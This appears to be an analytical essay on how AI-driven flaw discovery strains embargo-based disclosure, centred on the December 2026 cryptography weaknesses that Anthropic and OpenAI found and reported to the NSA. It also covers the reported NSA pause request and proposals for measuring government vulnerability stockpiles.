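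Coordinated disclosure relies on a flaw staying secret while the vendor works on a fix. Open-source projects often use an embargo, in which everyone who needs to prepare an update gets the details early and agrees to keep them secret until a set date.

*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August 2026 account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, whose AI agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Madhavapeddy could have used it well before the public patch was available. The programmer Simon Willison commented that existing embargo practices appear incompatible with discovery at this speed.

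This is one case, and Madhavapeddy is an expert who would have known how to direct the agents. It is still a serious problem for embargoes, because an attacker who hears a rumour knows that there is a flaw to find and where to search for it. Without a rumour, the attacker might have to search thousands of programs and could never be sure that another attempt was worth the money.

Embargoes are also riskier when more people need to know. If 20 teams receive advance notice and each has a 1% chance of letting a hint slip, there is about an 18% chance that at least one does. Such a hint used to be fairly harmless because an outsider needed time and skill to turn it into an exploit.

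Even if everyone who knows of a flaw keeps quiet, someone else may discover it independently. At the RAND rate of 5.7% a year, the chance of this happening during a 90-day reporting period is about 1.4%. If the rate were 50% a year, the chance would be about 16%. Cutting the period to two weeks would lower that 16% to about 3%, but many vendors could not finish a fix that quickly.

Companies that can write and ship a fix without telling anyone are best able to keep a flaw from attackers until it is fixed. Google can prepare a Chrome update internally and send it to users automatically. An open-source project often has to discuss a change in public and then wait for others to package it, and attackers can watch each step. Mandatory reports to governments create similar risks, because people who read even a short warning about an attack on a particular product learn where to look for the flaw.

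### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The same questions arose in December about weaknesses in encryption. A single vendor can fix an ordinary software flaw but not one of these, because thousands of products use the same published methods. Each product has to switch to a new method, which can take years. A spy agency that has stored encrypted messages could also read them if it later learned to break the method that protected them.

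Governments were already preparing for such a switch because a large quantum computer could break the methods that protect much of today's internet traffic, though nobody has built one yet. The US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should resist attacks from such a computer.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the affair to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

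On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards. Two days later, the NSA urged operators of sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. The NSA was responding to separate discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it privately and that affected encryption already in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the advice to Anthropic's paper, as many readers must have done. The NSA and two other US bodies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

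Britain's NCSC confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, would not name the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and called it "the domain of national security".

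In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

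Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses break the affected standards or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind them. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that RSA-2048, a widely used standard, was not broken. Without more details, people speculated, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

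In July, Anthropic publicly described its attack on HAWK, which nobody had deployed. This time it withheld the methods, which is reasonable when people already rely on them. But by the logic of the August case, the announcement itself helps a rival by confirming that there are weaknesses to find, that AI can find them, and that they lie outside the post-quantum standards.

### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

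Faisal relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency pushed back on the reports on 8 December. Both accounts of the request rely on unnamed sources, so its exact terms remain uncertain. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and defended testing models for cryptography skills before release.

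The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, accepts temporary secrecy but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people trust encryption because others have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also argues that a pause in the United States would do little to stop an adversary from making the same discovery. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

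The events support Goldwasser's second point, because two companies separately found weaknesses within months, though they have not said whether these were the same ones. If American companies can't count on being the only ones to find a weakness, the NSA can't either. The case for a pause is stronger if the main danger is theft, because a rival could copy a finished attack more easily than develop one. A small team with tight security would reduce that risk without stopping the work, but it would also give the NSA more influence over research that used to be open, and independent cryptographers could not check the results.

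### What the companies and governments gained

Two companies have used their own AI models to find weaknesses in widely used encryption, which gave them knowledge that most governments lack. For decades, the public assumed that if anyone had a secret way to weaken such encryption, it would be an agency such as the NSA. In this case, the companies told the NSA. The agency may have known already, but its public response suggests that the disclosures were at least important enough to change its advice.

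The US government gained early notice and a say in what the public learned. The companies did not say in their statement whether any law required them to go to the government first, but they had good reasons to. The government could warn operators of critical systems, and it had shown in June that it could use export controls to shut down a company's models in an evening. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

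The NSA both defends systems and exploits weaknesses in them, which makes this early notice hard for outsiders to evaluate. The equities charter directs agencies to report weaknesses in NSA-approved cryptography to the NSA, which must then submit them to the board. Nobody has said publicly whether the board considered the December findings. The NSA's call for faster migration helps defenders, and the agency would probably have stayed quiet if it only wanted to exploit the weaknesses. But the NSA could still use them against anyone slow to switch.

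Other countries depended on what the United States chose to share. Britain received a classified briefing and could confirm the discovery for itself. A country without such close intelligence ties may have had only the public warning.

Those who learn of a flaw first can also protect themselves sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and they know which methods to replace most urgently. Otto reports that the US government's deadline for its own transition is 2030. A small hospital doesn't know which of its systems use the affected methods and will mostly have to wait for its suppliers. Its staff may not notice the change on ordinary devices, because about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection and automatic updates will extend it, according to Martin.

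### Evidence that would show whether stockpiles are shrinking

Governments could settle much of this dispute without identifying any flaws. The US equities board could publish how many flaws it keeps each year, how many of its older ones outsiders have since found, and how long those had stayed secret. These figures would supply k and r in the model. If r rose sharply and k did not keep pace, AI would be shrinking the stockpile. China and other states are unlikely to publish such figures, so the evidence would cover only the United States.

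AI companies could estimate how many flaws are left for states to find. Two of them could search the same program separately and compare results. If one found 500 flaws, the other found 400 and they had 100 in common, the estimated total would be roughly 500 × 400 / 100 = 2,000 flaws. The true number would probably be higher, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. Repeating the test every six months would show whether the total was falling or new code was adding flaws as fast as vendors fixed them.

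The companies and the NSA could publish the methods and discovery dates for the December findings once most systems have switched. Cryptographers could then judge how serious the weaknesses were, and everyone else could see how long a few companies and governments had known about them.
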